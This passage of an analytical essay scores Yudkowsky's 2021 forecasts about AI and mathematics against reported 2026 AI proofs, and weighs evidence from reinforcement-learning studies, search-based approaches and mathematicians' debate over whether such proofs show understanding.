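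In one afternoon, the same model reused a known tool in a new place, made a routine extension and produced an idea that an expert considered original. Whether a system can produce new ideas (question c) seems to have no single answer, just like whether it has general procedures.

### Scoring the statements of 2021

The table gives Yudkowsky's 2021 statements and how they had turned out by early December 2026.

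| Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| He was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends | Right, though he gave no date or probability |
| At least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened, which earns him one bit over Christiano |
| GPT-3 is far below a person at the 10th percentile | Nobody ran his comparison; GPT-3's arithmetic supports him |
| Repeating arguments from the internet doesn't take the ability to do science | A distinction, not a forecast; AI has since done more than repeat |
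| Without much general intelligence, AI will do worse at research than a "village idiot" | Wrong for mathematics, unless the 2026 systems are generally intelligent |
| GPT-4 won't produce reasonable, correct science papers | Right |
| Designing nanomachines is a different order of problem from proving theorems | Untested |

Yudkowsky deserves some credit for anticipating the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2024 he told people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it, since the news was coming sooner or later. Still, someone can accept that an event could happen and think it quite unlikely. Tao guessed only 35 days before the proof that the hypothesis might hold out until 2050. Understanding AI reports that a panel of forecasters with strong records put a 10% chance on anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

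Ngo argued that AI would get better at science than a "village idiot" before it had general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, which Ngo called a strong prediction. AI now does mathematical research that very few people could do. Either this didn't require general intelligence and Yudkowsky was wrong, or the systems have a good deal of it and the successors of GPT-3 are no longer shallow. He could try to avoid both conclusions by arguing that mathematics needs less depth than other science.

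A correct proof of an open conjecture can't repeat a published proof, but it can borrow an approach from earlier work. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach to Navier–Stokes that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. In the Riemann proof, a person chose the direction. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The spanning tree result is better evidence of what a model can contribute by itself, since the paper on it credits the model with the main ideas.

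### What reinforcement learning adds

The 2026 systems also used reinforcement learning and chain of thought, so their proofs are only evidence of what models learn from predicting text to the extent that this later training draws out abilities the base model already had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave open base models and their reinforcement-trained versions the same problems, with many attempts at each. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right, a measure known as pass@*k*. The trained versions did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

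An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on each try. It solves about two on the first try, but after 256 tries at each problem it has solved about 99. Suppose the trained version solves 60 of the problems nine times out of ten and never solves the other 40. It solves about 54 on the first try and never more than 60, however many tries it gets. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at picking good solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of solutions they tried. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities.

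Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that pass@*k* rewards lucky guesses. The answers in AIME, an American competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed blindly 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and the right answer, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even at 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' answers and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked, so luck doesn't explain their whole result.

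Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, they trained a small model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so this wasn't a test of text prediction alone. But the results suggest that reinforcement learning can add something if it goes on long enough.

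The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write out any proof. The important difference is how many attempts it would need. If a base model needed 200 attempts to find an argument that a trained model finds on its first attempt, training could fairly be said to have drawn out an ability the base model already had. If it needed 10^100, the ability would be in the base model only in the sense that every book is in an alphabet. These experiments used small models and problems with known answers. Running the base models behind the 2026 proofs on the same theorems, with Lean to check the attempts, would be a much better test.

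Human text must have contributed a great deal in any case, because Stepanov's argument and theta lifts come from people's papers, and rewarding a model for correct proofs would hardly have led it to invent all of modern number theory first. The Riemann proof is good evidence that a model can learn advanced concepts from human writing and use them where nobody had before, but much weaker evidence that predicting the writing was enough to teach this skill.

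### Search in place of depth

Yudkowsky's remark about the ABC conjecture allows for a shallow mind that proves great theorems by remembering a lot and searching widely. Some of the 2026 results might seem within reach of such a mind. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that move points around by polynomial formulas. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that you can use a certain quantity to check whether such a function folds or flattens the space near a point. If the quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function does neither, and the conjecture was that you could then always reverse it with another polynomial function. The counterexample meets this condition but can't be reversed. It fits in a single social media post, and anyone can check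 it with algebra. In 2017 a forum user had remarked that some smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample.

The Straits Times reports that OpenAI ran thousands of agents in parallel for 88 hours to get the Navier–Stokes result. Even a thousand agents would put in 88,000 hours in that time, or about ten years of continuous work. But generations of mathematicians had presumably spent far longer on the problem, and nobody takes their false starts as a sign that they were shallow.

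Search also has limits. Suppose a proof requires 50 correct decisions in a row, each with ten plausible options. Trying every combination would take 10^50 attempts, which no computer could make. If a model chooses correctly 90% of the time, about one attempt in 190 succeeds. A proof checker such as Lean gives limited help, because it can reject a step that doesn't follow but can't identify which valid steps lead to a proof. So wide search can make up for occasional bad judgement in a long proof, but not for a complete lack of it. The number of attempts a system needed is therefore a useful measure of depth. Gowers's 17 minutes look better on this measure than 88 hours with thousands of agents, though the problems were of very different difficulty.

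Transfer between fields would be another sign of depth. The 2026 results cover prime numbers, fluids, infinite lists and networks, and few mathematicians could work in all of these. The results don't seem to come from a separate system for each field. That is far more transfer than Yudkowsky credited GPT-3 with. But success in all of these fields means producing an argument that a person or a computer can check. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's test case was nanotechnology, where ideas are much harder to check.

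### Solving problems and understanding them

The third possible sign of depth is new concepts that other people can use. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that mathematicians care more about these than about the theorems themselves. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Until recently, they wrote, a solution to a famous problem was a certain sign of new insights. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies announce results too fast for anyone to do this. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*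 (2026).

This weakens the most natural argument for depth. People infer deep thinking from a famous proof because every earlier solver was human and had to understand the subject. If an AI can prove the theorem without that understanding, the inference fails. The medallists didn't say that an AI had done this. They wrote that "AI-conceived ideas" would never come fully alive unless mathematicians developed them, so they assumed that the ideas exist.

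Eugenia Cheng, also a mathematician, went further and compared the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering, as The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports. The comparison fits a proof that nobody can follow, but it fits less well if people can work through the chain of theta lifts themselves.

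Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem proved over several decades, takes up thousands of pages, and no single mathematician can fully absorb it. He expects that some AI proofs may also need a whole community to interpret them. That seems a fair answer to anyone who thinks an unreadable proof must be shallow, but it leaves open whether these proofs contain anything new to interpret.

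Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's operator without invariant subspaces, which he calls a coupled-block construction. If others use such blocks to settle other questions, Claude will have given them a new tool. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with OpenAI's announcement of 6 October about a determinant named after Stepanov, so one AI result may already have helped to produce another. Benson-Tilsen would still ask whether the AI originated these concepts or only recombined human ones, and nobody can answer that yet for the Riemann proof. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the proof massively, perhaps very soon.
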